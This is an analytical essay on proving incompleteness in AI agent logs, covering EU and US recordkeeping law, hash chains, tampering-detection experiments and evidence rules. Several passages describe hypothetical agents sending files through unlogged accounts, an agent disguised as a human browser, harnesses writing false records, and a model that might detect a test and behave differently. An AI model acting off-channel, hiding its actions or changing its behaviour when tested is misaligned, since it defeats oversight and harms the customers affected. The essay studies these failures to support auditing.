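Two logging standards could make the EU duty to record more specific. ComplexDiscovery reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, entered its final ballot on 28 August 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that the European draft prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging, was listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September.

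Such standards could help either side. A claimant could use a list of required fields to identify what is missing from a log. A provider could benefit if the EU formally recognises a standard for this purpose, because the Act presumes that a provider following it meets the requirements it covers. That presumption would concern compliance with the Act, so a court hearing a claim about a leaked file would still have to decide whether the log was good enough to establish what happened.

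A more detailed list comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, proposed ways for agents to prove their identity and obtain permission to act. An IETF working group adopted the draft and has since replaced it with its own version. The July text, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires audit records to include:

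- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the tool or resource it tried to use
- the action it requested and whether it received permission
- the time and an identifier linking the record to the transaction or request
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and the reason for it

The draft also requires tamper-evident records, meaning that later changes can be detected. It leaves the retention period to each organisation's security policy.

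These fields would settle many disputes about permission, but the list omits the details of the action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that a record could meet the minimum without naming an email's recipient. The paper also notes that "MUST" in an IETF draft binds people who choose to implement it but creates no legal duty. A claimant could use the draft to show that better logging was feasible, but would need a statute or contract to show that it was required.

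### American duties that reach agents

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 12. Few American laws or judgments explicitly mention AI agents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Federal cybersecurity officials recommend logging, but only as guidance. A California statute bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation. A mortgage broker in California, for example, could not defend itself by saying that its agent acted on its own, but it could argue that the accountant leaked the file.

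Older recordkeeping rules for particular industries do cover agents, because they apply regardless of what software a business uses. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep copies of the business communications they send, for at least three years. A message that an AI agent sends to a client on the firm's behalf very probably counts. If the agent sends it from an account the firm does not archive, the firm would break the rule, just as it would if an employee had used a private phone.

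Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data that such a system used or produced. A rejected applicant could rely on this rule if an employer deleted the scores its hiring agent had assigned. But the rule covers records that the employer created or received. It does not require the employer to make its agent log every step, so it is much less help when an entry was never made.

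Health care law imposes a recording duty closer to the one in Article 12. The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and certain others to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data. This includes systems in which an AI agent reads patient files.

The form of the duty affects what a claimant can prove. A broker-dealer breaks the communications rule only if it failed to keep a message that someone sent. A client who suspects that an agent sent a message during seven unlogged minutes would first have to prove that the agent sent it, which is difficult without the log. Under Article 12 or the HIPAA rule, the client can prove a breach without proving what happened in those minutes, because an expert can inspect the system and establish that it had no way of recording a certain channel. That kind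 of breach is much more useful to a claimant, though it still doesn't prove that the agent used the channel.

### When a vendor holds the logs

Several companies often help build or supply an agent before anyone uses it. Suppose that in 2028 a retailer screens job applicants with an agent it rents from a software vendor. The vendor built the agent on another developer's harness, stores the logs on its own servers, and deletes them after 90 days. Five months after being rejected, an applicant complains that the agent never read her application.

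The Act assigns roles by what each company does. The definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* make the retailer the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority, and the vendor the provider, because it sells the system under its own name. A private person who has an agent book a holiday is neither. A bank that builds an agent under its own name for its own use is both, so it can't blame a separate provider for poor logging.

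An operator can also become the provider by accident. If the retailer used a general office agent to rank applicants, it could turn the agent into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

Once the roles are clear, the cause of the gap usually indicates where to look for the duty:

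| Cause of the gap | Who probably caused it | Where to look for a duty |
|---|---|---|
| The system could not record the event | Provider, perhaps because of the harness | Article 12 |
| Someone switched logging off | Operator | The provider's instructions and Article 26 |
| The agent had a password to an unlogged account | Operator | The provider's instructions and industry rules |
| Someone deleted the entry too early | Whoever controlled the log | Articles 19 and 26(6) |

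The retailer's case falls in the last row, and the answer depends on what "control" means. American courts have long interpreted the word because parties to a lawsuit must produce documents in their "possession, custody, or control". Some courts ask whether the party had a legal right to obtain the document, while others accept a practical ability to get it. ComplexDiscovery's tutorial asks readers to debate whether a company should be presumed to control vendor-held logs until it proves otherwise.

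If the retailer's contract let it download the logs, the retailer had control under either view and should have copied them before the 90 days ran out. If the contract gave it no access and the vendor refused every request, only the vendor had control and the duty to keep the logs.

This is a problem for an applicant who has sued only the retailer. The retailer would have a harder time avoiding responsibility under wage law, where the nursing-home company in *Comprehensive Healthcare* had to answer for punches that its time-clock system lost. Similarly, a broker-dealer that hires an outside firm to store its records remains responsible for them under Rule 17a-4. That approach seems fairer here too, because the retailer chose the vendor and could have insisted on access to the logs, while the applicant chose neither company. But Article 26(6) expressly limits the operator's duty to logs under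 its control, so a court would need another legal basis for holding the retailer responsible for the vendor's failure.

The harness developer is harder to hold responsible. The amended Article 25(4) requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Authorities will be able to fine companies that breach this duty. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. SWE-agent, the programming harness that lost rejected tool calls, is open source, so a provider that built a high-risk agent on it would have to find and repair the logging fault itself.

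### Contracts and public promises

A contract may supply the duty where no statute does, although this would extend the wage rule, because *Mt. Clemens* rested on a duty that Congress had imposed. Still, much of its reasoning applies if the operator made a promise directly to the claimant. Suppose the mortgage broker's customer agreement promises to record every message its agent sends and keep the records for two years. The broker could hardly complain that the customer's evidence was imprecise when the promised records would have supplied the missing detail. It also could not object that a court had imposed a new duty after the event, because the duty was in its own agreement.

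A contract between the operator and its vendor is less useful to the customer. American law generally lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to benefit that person, and software vendors commonly exclude such rights. The contract may still establish who controlled the logs and let the operator recover its losses from the vendor. Baker McKenzie advises companies to build the allocation of vendor responsibilities into their agent systems from the start.

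American courts usually enforce a promise made outside a contract only if the person suing relied on it, so a customer who never saw a company's advertisement that it logs everything its agent does would usually be unable to enforce that promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. Customers can't sue under the same federal statute, but state consumer laws may let them.

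The promise must also be specific enough to show whether it was broken. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a test for company claims that would also work well here. The claim must identify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. "Our agent is safe" fails this test. "We log every external action" is better, but it doesn't specify the actions, the period or who writes the records. To check it, an auditor would have to compare the agent's log with an independent record that no external action can bypass, and look for entries missing from either one.

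The company could more usefully promise that, from 1 January 2027, its mail gateway will record the recipient and attachments of every email the agent sends outside the company, and that the company will keep those records for two years. A customer could prove a breach of that promise without guessing what the company meant. The paper also advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it.

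Internal policies are a weaker source of duty. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recordkeeping that the law requires from recordkeeping that an organisation imposes on itself, and notes that the two are likely to overlap as companies prepare for outside audits. A company makes no promise to customers through a policy they never saw. If courts treated such a policy as binding, they would penalise companies that set themselves high standards and spare those with no policy.

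Internal documents can also help a claimant when the log is incomplete. Chappidi and colleagues separate records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments and deployment plans. If the broker's log has nothing for the seven minutes, its deployment plan may establish that someone gave the agent the password to the messaging account and decided not to log it.

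## Showing that the log is incomplete

A claimant who has identified a duty to keep records must then prove that the log does not meet it. Workers in the wage cases could do this from memory, but the mortgage broker's customer has only the log. That log would look the same whether the agent did nothing between 14:02 and 14:09 or sent the file from an account the log does not cover.

### How an action goes missing

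The evidence a claimant needs depends on why the entry is missing.

| Why the entry is missing | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Nobody designed the log to record the action | Logging specification and settings, or a test of the system |
| A software fault dropped the entry | Bug reports, a repeat of the fault, or an outside record |
| The harness left the action out or wrote something false | An outside record |
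| The agent acted off-channel | Records from the other channel, or of network traffic |
| Someone deleted the entry on schedule | Retention policy and deletion records |

Design gaps and scheduled deletions are usually the easiest to prove, because the company's documents describe them. ComplexDiscovery's tutorial recommends asking for the logging specification and its version history, the retention policy and any changes to it, and the sampling and redaction settings for the period in dispute. It predicts that companies will fight hardest over the settings, which establish what the log could have captured. If the broker's system logged one request in a hundred, the customer can prove that most requests have no entry, even if the customer knows nothing about the seven minutes.

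An expert can also test the system by giving the agent a dummy file, telling it to send the file through every channel it can reach, and checking which messages appear in the log. The test should use the software and settings from the day of the harm, but these may no longer exist. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. An outside regulator saves transcripts of the assistant's answers, then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

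The same paper ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The full text a model received as input when it chose an action usually vanishes when the request ends, unless the system stores it. Logs last longer, but the main question is often whether any exist. Outsiders tend to have the least access to this evidence, so a claimant should ask the operator and its vendors to preserve their records as early as possible.

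Software faults can be much harder to detect. The programming harness SWE-agent dropped tool calls, and Dai and colleagues found them only because their test environment separately recorded the messages between the harness and the model. Someone with only SWE-agent's record would have had no reason to suspect that calls were missing.

Sometimes a log contains every action but omits the connection between them. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, describes a company with two agents, one with access to confidential documents about a deal and another that sends messages to the trading desk. The company permits both activities, but it must not let information from the documents reach the traders. A log that lists each agent's actions can't establish whether it did. Janssen argues that the record would also have to classify the documents and the recipients in legally relevant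 terms and trace information from one to the other. A claimant should therefore complain about the missing link, because more entries of the same kind would not help. Janssen has designed an experiment to test this theory on panels of experts but has not yet reported results.

Nian and colleagues propose ways to measure how incomplete a log is. Their action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that have an entry, and record fidelity is the share of required details that an auditor can recover from those entries. If an agent sent 40 emails outside the company and the log lists 36, coverage is 90 percent. If each entry should name the recipient, the attachment and the approver, and all 36 lack only the approver, fidelity is 67 percent.

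An auditor can measure fidelity from the log and a list of required fields. Coverage is harder to measure because the auditor needs another source to learn that the agent sent 40 emails. An auditor can sometimes estimate the total from two incomplete logs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with steps such as approvals, where their measure can't distinguish an approval that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that logs may need to mark the start and end of each step. An approval step with a start but no end would at least show that something was missing.

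### What a hash chain proves

An operator accused of keeping an incomplete log may answer that the log is tamper-proof. This often means that software has protected the entries with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. In a chain, the software calculates each new code from the latest entry and the code before it. Here is a chain for the broker's agent, with invented four-character codes in place of the much longer real ones:

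```
entry 1: 14:01 task started
code 1 = hash(entry 1)            = 7c1e

entry 2: 14:02 opened income_statement.pdf
code 2 = hash(code 1 + entry 2)   = b409

entry 3: 14:09 task finished
code 3 = hash(code 2 + entry 3)   = e52d
```

Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to "opened brochure.pdf". An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a different code 2. That changes code 3 as well, and neither will match the codes stored in the log.

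An employee who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every code once the change is made, so that the altered chain looks consistent. To make such changes detectable, the broker can regularly send its latest code to an outsider, such as a public timestamping service. If the outsider holds e52d and the broker's chain now has a different code at that point, someone has rewritten the log.

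These methods can show integrity, that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not completeness, that every relevant action has an entry. If the agent sent the customer's file at 14:05 from an unlogged account, the harness wrote no entry for it, and the codes are still 7c1e, b409 and e52d, the same as if the agent had sent nothing.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a programming assistant called aider. They added a hash chain to its records and then made aider write false ones. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification. Anyone who knows how a hash chain is designed would expect this, but a judge who hears a witness call a log tamper-proof may not.

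A hash chain is still worth having. With a code held by an outsider, it can show that no employee edited the log after the customer complained. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is very little compared with the seconds a language model typically takes to respond. An operator would struggle to argue that this delay makes the protection impractical. But the system records only the calls that pass through it, so it misses off-channel actions.

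### Whether a careful reader can spot the problem

If the hash chain can't reveal a missing action, an expert might still hope to notice inconsistencies in the log. Dai and colleagues tested this with 115 records of programming tasks. They copied each record and removed, altered or invented one thing in the copy. Three AI models and a panel of twenty people then judged whether records had been tampered with. The models saw only one version at a time. Three people read each version, and the majority decided.

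The researchers revised their method of making the changes until a strong AI model that saw both versions side by side did no better than chance at picking out the altered one.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught most of the alterations, but it flagged two in five clean records as altered. The human panel missed nearly two-thirds of the alterations.

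Missing replies were especially hard to detect. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts of what had happened. Claude labeled 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek labeled faithful records unfaithful more often (11 of 14) than records with a missing reply (8 of 14).

The models were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in the programming tasks, identifying the fault in 74 to 91 percent of runs when the record was unaltered. An expert witness could likewise explain an agent's mistake convincingly without being able to vouch for the log behind it. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words. A lawyer who uses AI to review a log should therefore not rely on the AI's assurance that the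 log is well supported.

Newer, more capable models may notice more of these alterations. But if the harness omits an action that nothing else in the log depends on, the log may contain no sign of the omission.

### Comparing the log with a second record

A more reliable method is to compare the log with a record of the agent's actions kept by a separate system that neither the agent nor its harness can control. Dai and colleagues built such a system, which copied every message between the harness and the model and logged every program the agent started and every file it changed.

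They then compared the two records. Anything in the second record but not in the harness's log was a possible omission, and anything only in the harness's log was a possible invention or alteration. They wrote rules for each type of log to exclude harmless differences, such as error messages that the harness legitimately adds.

In the strictest test, these rules were fixed before the agents ran. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions, and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also found omissions that nobody had planted, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from some of the clean records.

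Fixing the rules in advance mattered. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records when the researchers used only the exclusions they had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and only one remained after the researchers added more exclusions. An operator should ask when the claimant's expert wrote the rules, because adjusting them after seeing the disputed log can make the result look more certain than it is.

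A second writer can also record false information. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's log, so the record of messages to the model contained the same false result. But the second writer had separately recorded that the test program ended with a failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. For the broker, the equivalent would be to check the agent's report that it sent nothing against the mail gateway or network records, rather than against another copy of the report.

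These results come from programming tasks of at most seven minutes, in an environment where the agents had no other route to the internet. An ordinary company can't assume those conditions. If the broker's agent can reach a messaging account through a connection that the second writer doesn't monitor, the message will appear in neither record.

The second writer may also belong to the operator, in which case the operator could alter that record too. In this study, the AI provider had kept its own copies of the model's 708 calls, and all of them matched the second record exactly. A claimant could ask a court to order a provider to hand over such copies, if they still exist. The copies would help establish what the agent asked to do, but not everything that happened afterwards.

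In the wage cases, the workers' own memories served much the same purpose as a second, separately kept record. For agents, that record has to come from an outside system, such as a mail gateway, a bank or a network monitor. If there was no such system, the claimant may be able to prove that the log could not record certain actions, but not that any particular action is missing.

### A month of emails

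*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes three verdicts for an auditor who has several records and must assess a claim that all of an agent's actions followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records prove that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if every action complied and there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

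The paper applies these verdicts to its fictional firm whose agent emails documents. Under the firm's policy, a person must approve a permission before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm. The permission must name the recipient and identify the attachment by its hash.

The firm claims that all the external emails with attachments that the agent sent in March 2026 followed the policy. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records the permissions, and a mail gateway records the deliveries.

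For one email, the three records agree. A person approved the permission at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the right attachment to the right recipient four seconds later.

Another email went to a press address. The agent's log includes a confirmation from its chat window, but the authorization server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this email broke the policy and contradicts the firm's claim about the whole month. The user may still have intended to send it, but the policy did not count a click in a chat window as approval.

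The evidence on a third email is missing because the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. None of the surviving records contains a permission for the email. The paper argues that it would be a mistake for an auditor to call this a violation, because the permission may have been in the lost part of the log. The auditor should call the question undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure.

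A gap in a log therefore does not by itself prove that the agent did something wrong. The firm may have broken a duty to keep records, and a regulator might be able to penalise it for that, but this does not establish whether someone approved the email. Similarly, the pottery's poor time records in *Mt. Clemens* did not prove that its workers had started production early.

Finally, the gateway lists four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log has only three. The log's signature is valid and its hash chain is intact. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its normal channel, or the log may have lost the entry. But a person could have used the account, in which case nothing is missing from the agent's log. The paper calls this email undecidable too, until another record identifies the sender.

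Because of this last possibility, claimants cannot prove a gap merely by showing that two records disagree. They also need to establish that both records were supposed to cover the same actions. A firm could make this much easier by giving its agent an email account that nobody else uses, or by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

The wording of the email might also provide a clue. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides statistical signals in an agent's text that let an auditor later identify which agent wrote it. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifying information, the figure fell to 22 to 24 percent. The operator would have to start using the technique before any dispute, and even a correct result would establish who wrote the text, not who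 sent it.

### Why a clean log cannot prove full compliance

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a log written only by the company under audit cannot establish that all the agent's actions complied. The proof assumes that the company may leave actions out of its log but does not invent any.

An agent sends two emails in a month, both with permission, and logs them. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent a third email without permission and left it out.

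An auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict whether the agent sent two emails that month or three. "Supported" would be wrong if it sent three, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it sent two, so an auditor who must never give a wrong verdict can only answer "undecidable". The same is true of any log that shows no violation, because the agent could always have done something else that was not logged. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because they would be valid either way.

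An incomplete log can still prove a violation. If the agent's own log records an email sent without permission, and a complete record of permissions confirms this, the company has broken its policy whatever else is missing. A damaging entry in a self-written log therefore helps a claimant more than the absence of one helps an operator.

But the proof requires a method that is never wrong, while a civil court usually asks only what is more likely than not. A judge could reasonably accept a clean log if an engineer explained how the logging worked and tests found that it rarely missed anything. Nearly all the misleading records that Dai and colleagues found among the unaltered ones came from SWE-agent, so the harness matters a great deal. A log from a harness with a good record in such tests deserves more trust than one from an untested harness.

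The operator should have to provide this sort of evidence if it wants to use a missing log entry in its own defence. In its tutorial, ComplexDiscovery argues that a missing entry has weight only if something other than the log establishes that the system would have recorded the action. It puts the burden of proving this on whoever relies on the missing entry, but acknowledges that it knows of no court decision that does so.

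The position seems fair because the operator chose how the log works and has the technical documents. It should also apply to claimants. A customer who says a missing entry proves concealment should have to show that the log would normally have contained one.

### Getting the log into evidence

American courts have no special rule for agent logs, so the ordinary rules of evidence apply. A party that wants to use a log must first authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the log is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party can do this with evidence that the system produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify the system in writing instead of testifying. The other side can still argue that the log is unreliable.

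Hearsay is usually less of an obstacle. The hearsay rule restricts statements that people made outside court, and an entry that software generated automatically is not a person's statement. If the log includes a manager's note approving an email, the operator may need the business records exception. A judge can exclude a business record if the way the operator prepared it makes it untrustworthy. A customer who offers the manager's note against the operator generally has an easier time, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them.

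Rule 803(7) allows a party to use a missing entry as evidence that something did not happen. The business must have regularly kept records of that kind of event, and the judge can reject the evidence if the other side shows that the circumstances make it untrustworthy. The broker might use this rule to argue that its agent sent no message between 14:02 and 14:09. That argument would be reasonable for the company's mail tool if the log regularly recorded emails sent through it, but it would fail for the messaging account, which the log never covered.

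None of these rules requires a complete log. A judge may admit the broker's log as a genuine record of what the harness wrote and then give little weight to its lack of entries about the messaging account. This is usually better for the customer than excluding the log, which may be the only evidence that the agent opened the file.

### The uncertain future of Rule 707

A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, might affect some of this evidence. It would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to certain machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert. Federal rulemakers published a draft for comment in August 2025.

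In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules can handle most AI evidence because experts must already justify the tools they use. But he says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

Reactions to the draft were mixed, and most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to recommend the rule for now. It prepared a narrower version, covering only AI output, for further study. Under this version, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, and would have to give the other side notice.

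Rule 707 is not in force, so a claimant with a case today cannot rely on it. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

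Even if the narrower draft became law, it would probably not cover most entries in an agent's log. It applies only to evidence that would require an expert if a person gave it. No expert is needed to state that a program sent an email at 14:05, and ordinary software usually writes that entry, even though an AI model requested the email. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the Texas Law Review, cites a committee memo that lists electric scales and blood pressure machines as examples of devices the proposed rule would not cover. A log entry of this kind is more like a scale reading than an AI system's opinion.

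The rule would matter more if a party used AI to interpret the log. Suppose the customer's lawyer asks a model whether the broker's log has been altered and offers the answer to the court without an expert. The draft would require proof that the model's method was reliable. In the study by Dai and colleagues, Gemini wrongly flagged 42 percent of clean records, which would be a strong reason to exclude an answer from Gemini.

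In its draft note, the committee also tells judges to consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A claimant could cite the note as a sign that the committee considers these questions important, but the note has no legal force while the rule remains a draft.

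## What the claimant must still prove

The mortgage broker's customer can still lose after proving that the broker had a duty to record its agent's messages and that the log left out everything sent from the messaging account. In wage cases, an employer's bad records help a worker prove how much unpaid work there was, but several federal appeals courts have held that they don't help prove that the worker did any unpaid work at all.

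### Osborn v. JAB Management

Tara Osborn helped maintain software that health workers in jails used to track inmates' care, and she gave those workers technical support. She was salaried, and she said the company's timekeeping system would not accept hours outside 8:00 to 5:00. After the company dismissed her in 2021, she sued for overtime, saying she had worked ten hours a day, some weekends, and about 15 hours of overtime a week. She lost without a trial, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the result in *Osborn v. JAB Management Services, Inc.* (2025).

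The company did not dispute that its records were inaccurate, so the trial court asked whether Osborn had proved her hours by a just and reasonable inference. The appeals court said this skipped a step. A worker must first prove, with ordinary evidence, that she did some unpaid overtime. The relaxed standard applies only after she has done so, and only to the amount of overtime.

The court found support for this in the facts of *Mt. Clemens*. The pottery workers claimed to work 40 hours a week before counting walking and preparation, so any time spent on those activities would be overtime.

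Osborn could set her own schedule, so work at odd hours did not have the same effect. She pointed to emails she sent at night, monthly server repairs that took at least three hours, and a ten-hour drive to a jail. But she offered no evidence of how many other hours she worked in those weeks, and she might have taken the time off during the day.

Her account of a normal week also lacked detail. When asked what filled ten hours a day, she answered, "Customer issues, the database, the reports". She did not estimate how long these tasks took or how often she did them. She admitted that support calls dropped sharply in April 2020, yet she estimated 15 hours a week throughout. She named former colleagues who could confirm her hours but did not obtain sworn statements from them.

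Osborn's lawyers' mistakes may have mattered as much as the legal test. They twice broke the local rules for answering the company's version of the facts, so the court treated those facts as admitted. A better-prepared worker in the same job might have reached a jury. The court said workers need not name specific dates if they can describe their routine in enough detail. It also concluded that Osborn would have lost even under the relaxed standard.

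### Whether other courts draw the same line

In *Viet v. Le* (2020), the Sixth Circuit rejected a similar claim from a man who said he typically worked 60 hours a week for a copier business but gave few details and no corroboration. The Seventh Circuit followed that decision in *Osborn* and cited the Eighth Circuit as agreeing. It also admitted that some of its own earlier opinions had not clearly separated the two questions.

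The Fifth Circuit's position is less clear. Its wording in *Five Star* lets a worker use the inference to prove that unpaid work occurred as well as how long it lasted, and its earlier decision in *Brennan v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1973) had done something similar for a group. Sixteen of the employees, who collected overdue accounts and repossessed cars, testified to unreported overtime. A government investigator found the same pattern after interviewing six employees and examining the company's records. The court held that this evidence could establish an initial case for all 37 employees. The company then had to show which of them had reported all their hours. It produced ten, and the trial judge excluded them and one other. The remaining 26 received back pay, although 11 of them had never testified.

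*Brennan* and *Osborn* can be reconciled. In *Brennan*, the government proved a general practice with ordinary evidence, and the court inferred that the practice also affected other people in the same jobs. Osborn was a single claimant who couldn't prove her own case. A customer who complains of one leak is much more like Osborn.

The rule in *Osborn* has a real drawback, because poor records can hide whether something happened as well as how often, and an operator that logs nothing deprives the customer of evidence of both. But letting the gap itself prove the harm would come close to strict liability. The customer can also meet the ordinary standard of proof without an eyewitness or a log entry, since circumstantial evidence is enough if it makes the customer's account more likely than not.

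### The fact of harm in an agent case

A claimant must show that this agent did the act and that the act harmed the claimant. Whether a missing log entry concerns the fact of harm or only its amount depends on the rule the agent allegedly broke.

Suppose a client lets a firm's purchasing agent spend up to $10,000 of its money each month. A supplier confirms that it received an unlogged payment in October but no longer knows how much. If the log already shows $10,000 of spending for October, the extra payment must have broken the limit. Only the size of the excess is uncertain, so the client is in the same position as the pottery workers. If the log shows $6,000, the payment may have been within the limit, and the client is in Osborn's position.

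What the customer must prove also depends on what the broker promised. If the broker promised never to send customer files to outsiders, proof that its agent sent them one file establishes a breach. If the agent could send files with a manager's approval, the customer must also prove that no manager approved the transfer.

The customer then has to connect the message to a loss. Suppose the rival lender withdrew a cheap loan offer after reading the income statement, and the customer can prove that the agent sent the statement at 14:05. If the accountant had already sent the lender the same statement at noon, the lender would probably have withdrawn the offer anyway. Even a complete log of the agent's activity would not record what the accountant did, so a gap in the log should not help the customer here.

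### Proof without a witness

Osborn lost her wage case because she described her work badly. The hardest difference to reconcile between the wage cases and agent disputes is that a stranger harmed by an agent cannot describe the agent's work at all.

The Tenth Circuit's *Scalia v. Paragon Contractors* (2020), a wage case, is a partial model. A contractor had used hundreds of unpaid children to harvest pecans in Utah. It kept no record of their work, refused to name its employees and told them to lie about the children. A news crew had filmed hundreds of children at the ranch on a school day in 2012. Several witnesses, including child workers, described the work at an earlier hearing, and 104 eligible children later filed sworn claim forms. The court accepted this evidence in place of live testimony from each child and upheld a finding that the contractor owed just over $1 million.

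For agent disputes, the film is the most useful part of the case. It came from outsiders and showed the work taking place even though the contractor had recorded nothing. The claim forms are a less useful model because each child could write down what he or she remembered.

#### Counterparties' records

Whoever received the agent's message or payment is usually the best substitute for a witness. In the broker's case, the rival lender received the income statement, and a court can order it to produce the message, with its sender, time and attachment. If the message came from the unlogged account at 14:05, the customer has most of the proof needed.

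The broker could still answer that an employee used the account, the same difficulty as with the email from a shared account. *Osborn* discusses an earlier case that suggests a solution. A Family Dollar worker was the only person with a key to the store, so she must have been there on any day it opened and closed. The court used this to estimate her hours, but the same reasoning can identify who acted. If only the agent had the password to the messaging account, a message from that account very probably came from the agent. If three employees also had the password, the customer will also need login records.

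Some counterparties cannot tell an agent from a person. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit in which an online marketplace accused the developer of an AI browser agent of using customers' accounts and disguising the agent's activity as human browsing. The trial court temporarily barred the agent from the site, but that order is on hold during an appeal. If the accusation is right, the marketplace's records of those visits might point to the customers rather than the agent. If an operator lets its agent pass as human, its argument that a human could have taken the disputed action should carry little weight.

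#### Effects on other systems

The leaked document may contain evidence of where it came from. If the broker's software stamps a reference number on every file it receives, and the lender's copy has that number, the accountant's original was not the source. This would rule out the main rival explanation, though one of the broker's own employees could still have leaked the document.

Other traces establish less. A charge on the AI provider's bill for 14:05 would show that the agent was active then, but not what it was doing. A record of outgoing network traffic might show the size and destination of a transfer, but not its contents. Several such traces together can make a strong case, particularly if their times and file sizes match. They are weakest when many causes could have produced the same effect. For example, a folder can disappear because an agent deleted it, an employee moved it or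 a disk failed.

#### Repeated runs

An expert can also rerun the agent's task with the same model, instructions, tools and files, and see what the agent does. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a single run proves little. The expert needs many runs and should report all of them, including those in which the agent did not do what the claimant alleges.

Suppose the agent sends the file through the messaging account in 3 runs out of 100. The broker would say that 3 percent is nowhere near "more likely than not". But the customer already knows that the file leaked, so the right comparison is with the other ways it could have leaked. If the chance of the accountant leaking it that day was 1 in 1,000, and nobody else had a copy, the probability that the agent was the source is roughly:

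```
0.03 / (0.03 + 0.001) = 0.97
```

The agent is much less likely to be the sender if this accountant often sends clients' statements to lenders. If there is a 10 percent chance that the accountant sent this one, the probability that the agent did falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.10), or 23 percent, ignoring the small chance that both sent it. The weak point is the 10 percent figure, because the accountant can't be tested in repeated runs as the agent can. American courts are also often wary of deciding what happened on a particular day from statistics alone. Repeated runs will therefore work best alongside evidence from that day, such as a login to the messaging account.

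A test in which the agent never leaks the file is weaker evidence for the broker than it appears. An agent that leaks files in 3 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of leaking none in 100 runs. Even with the original software, a web page the agent read may have changed, or the model may detect the test and become less likely to leak the file.

#### The agent's own account

A language model ordinarily has no memory of a finished run beyond the text that the harness saved and supplies again, so asking the agent what it did is different from questioning a worker who was there. If that text is the log, the agent can only interpret the log, and anything it adds about the seven minutes is a guess. If the harness saved a full transcript, the transcript is better evidence than the agent's summary of it, but even a full transcript may omit what a script did after the agent started it.

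The wording of the question can also influence the answer. "Why did you send the file?" invites a confession, and "Confirm that you followed the policy" invites a denial of wrongdoing. An examiner should ask neutral questions several times, in fresh sessions, and keep every answer.

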